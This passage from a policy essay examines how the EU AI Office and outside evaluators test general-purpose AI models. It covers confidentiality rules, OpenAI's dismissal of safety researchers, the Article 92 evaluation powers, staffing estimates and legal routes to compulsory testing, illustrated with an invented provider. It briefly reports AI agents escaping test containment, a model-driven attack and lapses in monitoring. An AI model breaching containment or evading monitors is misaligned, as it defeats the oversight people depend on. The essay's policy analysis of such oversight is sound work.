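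The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo Research can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for providing such confirmations. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep awkward facts out of the report when the only evidence is what an employee said.

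Redactions can leave a report honest but hard to check. In its November review of how Anthropic's models speed up research, METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to thezvi, METR said the redactions covered some of the key findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. The October review has a similar problem, though Anthropic didn't change its text. The reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring because of examples that are not in the public version. Readers know that this evidence exists and which way it points, which is far better than silence, but other experts can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

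The AI Office could judge that if it had the examples, since signatories may redact what they send it only if national security law requires them to. But it is unclear whether the Code entitles the AI Office to receive a review like this one. Measure 7.4 covers reports from evaluators who took part in testing a model under Appendix 3.5, whereas METR reviewed a company's wider argument about its risks.

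The Code's limit of 30 business days on blocking publication protects only evaluators who study a model after release. Appendix 3.5 sets no such limit for those who test before release, so how soon they can publish depends on their contracts. The European Commission plans to ask experts in January on what grounds, and for how long, a provider might redact or delay an embedded evaluator's report, and how the report should show what is missing. A good minimum would be to apply the limit to all outside evaluators and always let them say whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

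### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

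Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

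OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

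Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and has not published its evidence. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and none of the three has shown that the stated reasons were a pretext. But even if the dismissals were justified, an engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know how to avoid doing the same, and may decide to tell evaluators as little as possible.

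According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers asked OpenAI in their letter to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This was a sensible remedy, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Apollo Research's later terms are clearer on this point because they specify which employees the team may speak to freely, though clear rules can also be restrictive.

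The Code would not have settled the dispute. Measure 8.3's examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against people who give "competent authorities" information about systemic risks, if they reasonably believe the information is true. That covers an employee who writes to the AI Office but not one who tells METR, because METR is a private organisation.

### Reporting straight to the AI Office

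The Code already gives evaluators a limited way to report directly to the AI Office. When a signatory submits its Model Report, it must either describe the access and resources it gave its evaluators or have the evaluators send that information to the AI Office themselves. Having them send their findings the same way would be a modest step.

Officials would then read the evaluator's account before the provider could soften it, and in Northlight's case they might hear of the flaw on Monday. A duty to report would also protect evaluators better than a right to report. A provider may drop an evaluator who chose to report to the regulator, but it would gain little by replacing one who was required to, because the next evaluator would have the same duty.

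The EU has a precedent in financial auditing. Under a 2014 regulation, auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers must promptly tell the supervisor about certain serious problems, such as a threat to the company's survival. Reporting in good faith does not breach the auditor's contract. AI evaluators would need the same protection, since most sign confidentiality agreements.

Providers could object that they would share less with evaluators who report to the regulator. That would make the work harder for embedded evaluators, who depend on frank conversations. Early findings can also be wrong. For example, the evaluator's 18 successes might have come from an outdated version of the filter, and the AI Office has too few staff to investigate every such mistake.

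Both problems are smaller if evaluators send their final reports to the provider and the AI Office at the same time, and report a finding immediately only when it is serious and the launch is close. The provider could have a day to point out factual errors, but the evaluator would decide whether to correct them. The evaluator would still have no veto, but officials would know about the flaw while they could still question Northlight about it.

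Some findings should stay confidential for a while. If an evaluator discovers a short prompt that makes several models explain how to culture a dangerous virus, publishing the prompt would help attackers before anyone could respond. The evaluator can usually still report that the safeguards failed, and how often, without revealing the method. The other providers need to know the method, though, and an evaluator bound to one company may not be free to tell them, so the AI Office could warn them instead. Copies of open-weight models already in circulation may be impossible to repair, so the method might have to stay secret much longer.

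Confidentiality also makes it easier to hide an embarrassing result, so it needs a time limit. The Code's exception to the 30-day rule, for findings too risky to publish, has no time limit, and the provider would probably be the first to invoke it. The AI Office should be able to review that claim, because a provider whose filter has just failed is badly placed to judge whether the finding is too risky to publish.

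### Researchers nobody invited

Many people who find flaws have no contract with the provider. A doctoral student with an ordinary account might find the same weakness in Heron as the paid evaluator. But Northlight's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, so the student risks losing the account and perhaps being sued, and can most easily avoid this by telling nobody.

Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that AI is far behind software security in how flaws are reported. They recommend that companies run broad programmes for reporting flaws and offer legal safe harbours, which are promises not to punish or sue researchers for work done within agreed limits. They also want a standard reporting form, so that companies can reproduce and rank flaws more easily, and better ways to pass reports on to everyone a flaw may affect.

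The Code protects these researchers from legal and technical retaliation only if a signatory has accepted them as independent external evaluators for testing after release, so the student would first have to apply. The Code also lists anonymous reporting channels and rewards for reported flaws as examples of ways to monitor a model, which signatories must consider but need not adopt.

The main objection to wider protection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Northlight can't see a user's motives, so when someone is extracting instructions for an attack, it may have to suspend the account before finding out why. A safe harbour should allow that, provided the company restores the account once it is clear the user was doing research. Protection should depend on what people do with a flaw rather than on their credentials, so that it covers the student who reported the flaw but not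 a criminal who kept it secret and used it. The conditions that the Code already sets for evaluators who test after release would work well for this.

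## Testing by the regulator itself

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to test GPAI models on the EU market or have experts do it. A provider can turn away other evaluators it dislikes, but it risks a large fine if it refuses access for these tests. The AI Office's testers don't depend on the provider for their next contract, and the European Commission can act on what they find. If they could test enough models early enough, the EU might not need to make providers hire evaluators.

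### From a question to a test

The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), and require the provider to comply with the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these new powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI.

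Suppose Northlight, the invented provider from earlier, reports that its flagship model Heron poses little cyber risk, and then several hospitals say that attackers used Heron to break into their networks. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page leads from there to a test in these steps:

1. The AI Office needs a ground for the evaluation. It may check whether Northlight complies with the Act, if the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient. Or it may investigate systemic risks at EU level, in which case it need not ask for documents first.
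2. It consults the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Board has no veto.
3. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with Northlight about its internal tests and safeguards before it asks for access.
4. The Commission decides whether to appoint independent experts to test on its behalf.
5. The Commission requests access. It must state the legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

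Article 92 doesn't require the AI Office to suspect that a provider broke the law before investigating systemic risks. It gives an alert from the Commission's panel of scientists as a particular reason to investigate, but an alert isn't necessary. The AI Office could therefore arguably test every new flagship model routinely. A provider might reply that an investigation needs some specific concern, and no court has ruled on this yet.

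Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. If Northlight's turnover is €10 billion, refusing access could cost it €300 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three quarters of that. According to Mondaq, the AI Office must establish that the breach was intentional or negligent before it can impose a fine.

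Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to serious and substantiated concern about that risk. A private evaluator's report could prompt such an evaluation but could not replace it. The AI Office therefore needs some ability to test models even if the EU makes private testing compulsory.

### What the Commission can ask to see

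The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can extend to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. Testers may also be able to inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with the model. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and for further access beyond that.

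The Commission writes its own list of the access it needs, and the provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. No private evaluator has been promised as much. The METR team inside Anthropic cannot see the architecture of the company's models, and OpenAI decides whether Transluce may have anything beyond the list they agreed on.

The Commission can also set minimum speeds for access. Without them, a provider could grant access that is too slow to be useful. For example, a test that sends 100,000 prompts one after another would take about 28 hours at one prompt per second, but more than two months at one per minute.

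Under the same regulation, the Commission can have the provider switch off any logging that could record its tests, as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. This prevents Northlight from seeing which attacks the officials tried and blocking only those. The Code gives private evaluators similar protection, but they have few ways to check that the provider complies, whereas officials with access to the hosting infrastructure could check directly.

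Like the Code's ban on storing test runs, switching off the logs could keep Northlight from noticing if Heron got out of a test environment, so the Commission would have to keep complete records and watch the model in real time. Copies of the weights on official computers would also attract spies. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to have adequate cybersecurity, but it would usually be safer to leave the weights on the provider's servers and test the model there.

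If testing reveals an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before completing a full case, including keeping a model off the market, as long as it has made a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. Imposing a fine takes longer. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages, and the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each formal request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

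### Experts who test for the Commission

The Commission can find experts through an open call, keep a standing list of those who qualify, and appoint people from the list without a new competition. It can also buy the work through ordinary public procurement, or directly appoint existing members of its Scientific Panel as experts.

Before appointing an expert, the European Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also check for contracts between the expert and any provider, including competitors of the company under test, over at least the previous 12 months. The Code requires no such check for the evaluators that providers hire. The Commission must also take into account whether it has appointed the expert before, presumably because someone who relies on it for repeat work may start to report what it hopes to hear.

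These are factors to weigh, so a recent contract does not automatically rule an expert out. If it did, the Commission would lose many of the people who know the work best. Scientific Panel member Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which is now working inside OpenAI. Miles Brundage is also a member, and his organisation AVERI uses several companies' models for free. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. But declaring a conflict doesn't remove it, and it would be odd for the Commission to send someone from Apollo Research to test an OpenAI model this winter.

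The provider can object to an expert in writing. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. That is a high standard, and the regulation does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission decides. A lower standard would let providers delay a test by objecting to one expert after another, and might let them remove the most capable experts.

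### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office first used its formal powers in late August, when it sent requests for information, most likely on Monday the 24th. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, confirmed that the Commission had already used the powers that week, so Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right. That date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen the following weekend, which The Star mentions.

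Sources also disagree about how many companies got which questions. A Commission spokesman gave a total of more than 30 companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In October, TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quoted Virkkunen as saying that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety, and about 20 got questions about copyright and training data. Those figures add up to roughly the spokesman's total, so reports of more than 30 requests about copyright alone are probably wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

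The safety questions covered protection against theft, the monitoring of models after release, and outside testing. The Commission asked how much access developers give external evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety advice, Euractiv reported. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the Commission had sent the questions with guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. She added that such evaluations need expertise and enough time because the models are becoming harder to assess.

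In November she went further. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to have external experts test them. Article 55 contains no such obligation. She may have been summarising the Code, or the Commission may now believe that such a provider can't meet Article 55 without external testing. A remark to journalists doesn't change the law, but a provider without outside evaluators should probably expect to defend that choice.

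The Commission then turned to the incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests. Virkkunen called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October, and on 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, which panel members had helped to write. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

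Virkkunen's reasons for asking show the limits of supervision that relies on what companies report. Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A test might reveal behaviour that a company doesn't know about and so can't disclose in response to an information request.

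As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of an Article 92 evaluation by the AI Office. Virkkunen told ECO that the AI Office was still analysing the replies to its August questions, that requests for information always come first, and that formal investigations were possible later. The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November mentions "first enforcement actions" but no evaluation. The Act does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so the AI Office could have carried one out confidentially, though that would be surprising at this stage. Officials can also test models without using Article 92, by downloading an open-weight model or opening an ordinary customer account.

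### The Scientific Panel

The panel is the AI Office's main source of outside advice. The Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026 for renewable 24-month terms, with no more than three from any one country. Most are academics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. Its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter.

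The scientific panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority and must include the relevant facts and reasons. If all 60 members vote, a majority is 31. The panel can also start a request for information if a third of its members, or 20, support it. The Commission can then ask for documents, evaluate the model or request measures, but an alert doesn't oblige it to do any of these.

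An alert gives the AI Office a strong justification for testing a model. But panel members can only issue alerts about risks they know of, and most have no special access to unreleased models. They will often have to rely on published research, incidents and reports from private evaluators. The evaluators' reports therefore also help the AI Office decide what to test.

At the November meeting, panel members were still working out the scope of their first projects on evaluation and on the main risks. For day-to-day help with testing, the AI Office has a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who is also on the panel. The European Commission announced in August that the office had also opened a secure tool for whistleblowers at AI companies and a channel for complaints from businesses that build on other companies' models. Either could bring in a concern specific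 enough to justify a test.

### How many models the AI Office could test

The AI Office has large powers but a small staff. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The safety staff can't all test models, because they also have to read Model Reports, analyse replies, follow up incidents and advise providers.

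Suppose 10 of them test full-time. The earlier estimate was 80 person-days for each risk, or 320 for all four, and a tester works 220 days a year:

10 testers × 220 days ÷ 320 days per model ≈ 7 models a year

They could instead do about 27 evaluations of a single risk. With 19 more testers, half of the 38 extra posts the Commission has proposed for the whole AI Office, they could test about 20 models a year.

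Ten people also can't cover every subject, since that leaves two or three for each risk. The AI Office therefore buys in expertise. A consortium of the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone and the French testing laboratory LNE supports it on cyber risk, METR advises it on loss of control, and the Office has contracts for other risks. Its call for tenders also included a part on the safety and security of AI agents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps too, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model.

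Contractors let a small office test more, but they bring back some of the conflicts of interest that public testing is supposed to avoid, particularly if a consultancy also has contracts with providers. The 12-month look-back should reveal such contracts when the Commission appoints experts for an Article 92 evaluation. It doesn't obviously apply to a contractor who only designs the tests, even though a poorly designed test can miss a flaw as easily as a careless tester can.

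The Commission plans to set up a dedicated body in 2027 to evaluate models. This body would help most if it had its own permanent testers and secure computers, so that the EU kept what it learned from one evaluation to the next. If it mainly outsourced the work to the same few firms that providers hire, the number of capable testers in Europe would hardly change.

### The British example

Britain already has a public tester of this kind, the AI Security Institute. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the science and technology department, and renamed it in February 2025. By the end of 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, some before release.

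That is about 15 models a year. At the same ratio of staff to models, 10 testers at the AI Office would manage one or two a year, well below the estimate of seven. This comparison understates what the testers could do, since many of the institute's staff do research or build testing tools, and the institute had fewer people at the start. But the comparison still suggests that good public testing takes more preparation than the 320 days in the estimate.

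The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or make a company change one. Companies give it access voluntarily, partly because they get expert advice, some of it based on secret information about threats, without giving evidence to a regulator. It can therefore test a model before release, when problems are easiest to fix. But a company can limit testing to a few days or stop cooperating, and it decides for itself what to do about the findings.

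Unlike the British institute, the AI Office can insist on access and then act on the results, but a provider has more reason to be guarded with it. Northlight's engineers might tell the British institute about a doubtful result, but not an official who could help to fine the company 3% of turnover. The AI Office also has less secret information to draw on, because national security remains the responsibility of the member states, whose intelligence services would have to choose to share what they know.

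A separate EU evaluation body could combine the two roles if it tested models by agreement before release and left penalties to the AI Office. Companies would want to know when it had to report a finding to the AI Office. If it never had to, it would be an adviser with no more power than the UK's AI Security Institute. Requiring it to report serious dangers, but not every minor failing, might preserve enough trust on both sides.

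An EU body would need the same containment rules as any private firm, because the institute's incidents in 2026 showed that public testers are not automatically safer.

### Could public testing replace hired evaluators?

There is a reasonable case that the AI Office's own testing could replace a mandate for private testing. Article 92 covers every provider, including Meta and the Chinese developers that have not signed the Code. Officials can use the same tests on all of them, which makes the results comparable, and nobody at the AI Office loses income if a provider dislikes a report. Mandatory private testing would also cost money and could create a market in cheap certificates.

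Nor would the AI Office have to test every model to influence all of them. Suppose it picked seven of 40 covered models at random each year, a 17.5% chance for each, and would find a hidden weakness half the time. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the expected fine for hiding the weakness would be at most:

0.175 × 0.5 × €300 million ≈ €26 million

That is close to the €28 million that a four-week delay cost in an earlier example, so the threat of a random test could offset much of the gain from concealment. For a provider with a turnover of €500 million, the expected fine would be only €1.3 million. Real fines would often be below the maximum. The deterrent also largely disappears if the AI Office tests only after the press has reported a problem, because a weakness that nobody has noticed would then carry little risk of a fine.

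Deterrence doesn't help with flaws that the provider has not found, however, and for these it matters how many models get a second look. In the earlier illustration, a company's own staff missed 40 of 100 serious flaws. Suppose that adding public testers would cut this to 20, and adding private evaluators only to 32, because private evaluators think more like company staff. If public testers cover *n* of 40 models and nobody else tests from outside, the average number of missed flaws per model is:

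40 − 0.5*n*

With seven models, that is 36.5, which is worse than the 32 from mediocre private testing of all 40. Public testing alone would match that 32 only at 16 models a year. The AI Office can't test that many now, but it would exceed that number if more staff let it test 20 a year. It could also do better than this average by choosing the most dangerous models. Anyone who opposes a private mandate because public testing is better should therefore also support a much larger budget for the AI Office.

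Delay is harder to fix with money. When Virkkunen spoke on 9 November, 11 weeks had passed since the August requests, and the AI Office was still reading the replies. If it then consulted the Board, appointed experts, requested access and spent 20 days testing, the provider might well have a newer flagship model on sale before the results were in. The Commission can skip the document stage when it investigates a systemic risk, and a standing list of experts would save more time. But officials will rarely finish a process with this many formal steps before a launch they learn about at short notice.

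The AI Office may not be able to compel access to a model before its launch. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official said the Commission won't apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act will apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. If the Commission keeps to that position, it will need providers' consent to test models before release, as the British institute does. The private evaluators whom the Code requires do most of their work before release.

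Public testers don't have to please a client, but they face political pressures that private evaluators don't. Most of the leading developers are American, and a harsh finding against one of them could become part of a trade dispute. A Commission eager to attract AI investment might also be reluctant to scrutinise a European champion such as Mistral too closely.

For the next few years, the AI Office will probably get the most from its testers by having them repeat parts of private evaluations and investigate the models that worry it most. Ten testers could do about 27 single-risk checks a year, enough to check every new flagship model at least once if companies release 12 a year. Private evaluators also have a good reason to be thorough if they know that officials may soon run the same tests with full access.

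## How the EU could make outside testing compulsory

If Virkkunen is right that the AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to use outside testers, the EU only has to enforce that requirement. Otherwise, the EU needs a new rule, and most ways of making one depend on the consent of the member states, the European Parliament or the companies.

### Does Article 55 already require outside testers?

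A provider that wants to keep its testing in-house has a good argument from the text of the AI Act. Article 55 doesn't specify who must do the adversarial testing, and recital 114 offers internal and independent external testing as alternatives. Parliament's 2023 draft named independent experts in an article, but the negotiators removed them. When EU legislators want an outside check, they usually write it into the law, as they did for platforms in the Digital Services Act and for certain high-risk AI systems elsewhere in the AI Act. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended many parts of the Act but left Article 55 unchanged. On this view, the provider may choose who does the testing, and the AI Office may not remove that choice by measuring every company against Appendix 3.5 of the Code.

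The AI Office could reply that the choice has limits. Article 55 requires testing that reflects the state of the art, which changes over time. By 2026 all the largest Western developers had let outsiders assess their models or how they handled those models, so a company that relies only on its own staff may no longer meet that standard.

The wording favours the provider. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, providers must evaluate models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". "State of the art" describes the protocols and tools, and a company's own staff can use excellent ones. The best counterargument is that a protocol can specify who does what. In many drug trials, for example, the protocol requires that the doctors who assess the patients not know who received the drug. A protocol for testing AI models could require independent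 testers in the same way. But the protocol also has to be standardised, and no generally accepted standard yet requires independence.

The Commission also weakened its own case when it published an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code lets a signatory release a model without outside evaluators if its search for them fails, so the Commission has accepted that a provider can sometimes satisfy Article 55 with internal testing alone.

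The Code can still ask for outside testing, though. Under Article 56 of the Act, codes should cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, so they can go further, and nobody has to sign them. Recital 114 also qualifies the provider's choice with "as appropriate".

The dispute would probably reach the EU courts after the Commission fined a provider for breaching Article 55. The judges would have to decide whether a "protocol" can cover who runs a test as well as how it is run. If it can, they would need evidence that independent testing had become standard for the risk in question. Such evidence would be easier to find for biological weapons than for large-scale manipulation. The judges would also have to decide whether the provider could have known what the law required, because EU law does not allow fines without a clear legal basis.

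The Commission would probably lose if it argued that Article 55 always requires outside testers. It would have a better chance arguing that a particular provider's internal testing was inadequate. For example, if a provider's staff had missed dangerous abilities in three successive models, the Commission could argue that the same staff using the same methods could not adequately test the fourth.

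### What following the Code is worth in law

Following the Code helps a signatory show that it complies with Article 55, but not conclusively. Conforming to a harmonised standard is stronger evidence of compliance because, under Article 40 of the Act, the law presumes that a model that conforms meets the obligations the standard covers, provided the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal.

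Suppose Northlight has outsiders test Heron for 20 days, as the Code suggests, and attackers later use Heron against hospitals. Suppose also that the Commission believes the evaluators used outdated methods. Northlight's adherence to the Code counts in its favour, but the Commission can weigh it against other evidence and still find a breach. If Northlight had followed a harmonised standard that prescribed the same test, the Commission would first have to rebut the presumption that Northlight had complied, for instance by showing that it had departed from the standard.

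Recital 41 of the Omnibus confirms that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create this presumption. But according to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, providers can get it from common specifications, technical rules that the Commission may write itself if standardisation fails.

All three instruments leave providers another way to comply. Providers would benefit from following a standard that included outside testing, but they could still try to prove that their own approach was good enough.

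### Routes to a binding rule

Until July, Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of a law, and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act did not explain the phrase, but it might have meant that every provider had to meet the Code's terms, including companies that had refused to sign. The European Parliament and Council removed the power through the Omnibus because they did not consider formal approval strictly necessary for codes with so little legal effect. Proposals to make the Code binding in this way are now out of date.

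Six routes remain. The times are rough estimates:

| Route | Time needed | Who would be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce Article 55 | Several years, if the case goes to court | One provider at first, and others if the courts agree |
| Revise the Code | Under a year | Companies that sign the new version |
| Replace the Code with common rules | One to two years | Every provider of a model with systemic risk |
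| Adopt a harmonised standard or common specifications | Two years or more | Every such provider, but each may use an alternative |
| Change the documentation rules | About a year | Every such provider, but only by having to explain |
| Amend Article 55 | Eight months at best, probably two years or more | Every such provider |

The Commission could fine Northlight for inadequate testing under Article 55, but it has no clear power simply to order Northlight to hire outside testers. Its power to order a provider to comply, as described on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, mentions only Articles 53 and 54, even though it can demand the documents that providers draw up under Articles 53 and 55, according to the *Article 91* page. It can also restrict a model, or require Northlight to reduce a risk after an evaluation under Article 92.

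The Commission might achieve more by negotiating. If a provider offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. An offer to have outsiders check a repaired safeguard would probably qualify, but an offer to have them test every future model fits the wording less well, because the commitment must address a systemic risk that the Commission has raised.

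Revising the Code is quicker. The first Code took about eight months from first draft to final text, and a revision of Appendix 3.5 alone should take less. The revision could stop companies from using a model as a safe reference model if no outsider has tested it, and it could have the AI Office decide whether a search for evaluators has really failed. But companies must agree to the new version, and a stricter version gives them more reason to refuse.

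The Commission has some leverage over companies that refuse to sign the Code. Under Article 56(9), it may issue common rules for carrying out Article 55 if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate. A committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft rules and can block them. The rules would bind Meta and the Chinese developers as well as the signatories.

But the Commission would first have to reverse its 2025 opinion, and companies that had followed the Code would lose their easiest way to demonstrate compliance. Providers could also argue that the power has lapsed, because the provision begins with the words "If, by 2 August 2025". Even if it has not, the dispute over Article 55 would still matter. If that article leaves the choice of testers to providers, a common rule that removed the choice would be unlawful, because the Court of Justice held in a 2014 case about the EU's job-placement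 network that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it. Article 56(9) is therefore more useful as a threat during negotiations over the Code than as a way to make outside testing compulsory.

Standards take longer. The European Commission says the ones that standards bodies are now writing focus on high-risk systems, so standards for GPAI models would need a new request. Late standards were one reason the Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems in regulated products. If the standards bodies refuse a request or miss its deadline, the Commission can write common specifications. A provider that didn't follow these would have to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. For in-house red teaming, the provider would have to show that its own employees were as good a check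 on it as outsiders, which would be difficult.

The Commission could change the documentation rules without the companies' agreement. It can amend Annex XI, which lists the required technical documentation, through a delegated act. The act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. The annex already covers external testing "where applicable". The Commission could amend it to require every provider to record which risks outsiders tested for and what access they had, and to give reasons where there was no outside test. The duty to keep these documents comes from Article 53, so the Commission could order a provider to comply. Providers would not have to hire an evaluator, but non-signatories would have to justify not doing so in the same form as signatories. The Commission has no similar power to amend Article 55.

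Only an amendment to Article 55 would settle whether outside testing is compulsory, and a few sentences might be enough. The Omnibus shows that the EU can amend the Act quickly. The Commission published its draft on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), and the law entered into force just over eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. But legislators had a deadline, because they were trying to postpone rules that would otherwise have applied from 2 August. The original Act took more than three years.

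Reopening the law is also politically risky, because negotiations over a proposal to strengthen Article 55 could end up weakening it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complains that the Commission presented its Omnibus proposals as technical, but that they ended up being used to deregulate, delaying some duties and weakening others. EDRi could be expected to object because it campaigns against such changes, but the Omnibus did delay important duties. The alternative is to wait for the Act's general review, due by August 2029, but by then providers will have released several more generations of models.

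### Which models, which risks and whose evaluators

It would be better to base compulsory outside testing on a model's abilities than to require it for every model with systemic risk or every "new flagship". Outsiders would have to test a model for a given risk if it was more dangerous in that respect than the last model they had tested for it. If Heron's successor is better at hacking but no more dangerous in biology or the other two areas, it would need one outside test instead of four. At the 80 person-days per risk assumed earlier, this would save 240 person-days. A mandate for every model with systemic risk would be simple to write, but at the current threshold it would soon send scarce evaluators to dozens of mediocre models. A mandate for new flagships would concentrate their work, but a company could avoid it by not calling its model a flagship.

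Evaluators have more experience testing for weapons and cyber offence risks than for large-scale manipulation, so a legal duty to test for all four of the Code's fixed risks might at first produce weak reports on manipulation. But if the law leaves manipulation out, few companies will pay anyone to develop better tests. The EU could start with weapons and cyber offence and set a date for the other two risks, so that evaluators know there will be work.

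The timing of outside tests should also depend on the risk. A public release gives criminals access to a model's knowledge of weapons and hacking, so outsiders should test for that knowledge before release. Loss of control can begin months earlier, when staff first let a model work on the company's own systems, so outsiders should check for it regularly. Manipulation over long conversations is hard to study in 20 days, and evaluators may learn more about it from how people use the model after release.

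The evidence from Gujarat favours having someone other than the provider pick the evaluator, and the AI Act now contains a model for this. The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for pre-market assessments of certain high-risk systems, such as some built into very large online platforms. Under the new Article 75(1e), the Commission entrusts the work to an approved private body, the provider pays that body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body performs it badly. Nobody has tried this yet, because the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It is still a useful precedent, since EU legislators have accepted that a company may have to pay for an assessor it did not choose.

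Copying it could expose the EU to lawsuits from providers whose secrets leaked during a test, because these assessors act on the Commission's behalf. A provider could also defend a dangerous release by pointing out that the Commission's own evaluator had not objected. An approved list avoids some of these problems, because the provider makes the final choice of assessor and remains responsible for it.

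### One release under two designs

Suppose Northlight plans to launch Heron 2 on 1 March. Under the first design, an auditor chosen by Northlight examines the company's safety work every October. Under the second, Northlight must have its new flagship models tested before release by an evaluator from a list the AI Office has approved.

Northlight's monitoring of an internal version fails for two weeks in January. The filter against cyberattacks works badly in Estonian and Maltese. In June, an update lets the model work unsupervised for days, and Northlight wrongly treats this as a minor change.

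| When | Annual audit | Test before release |
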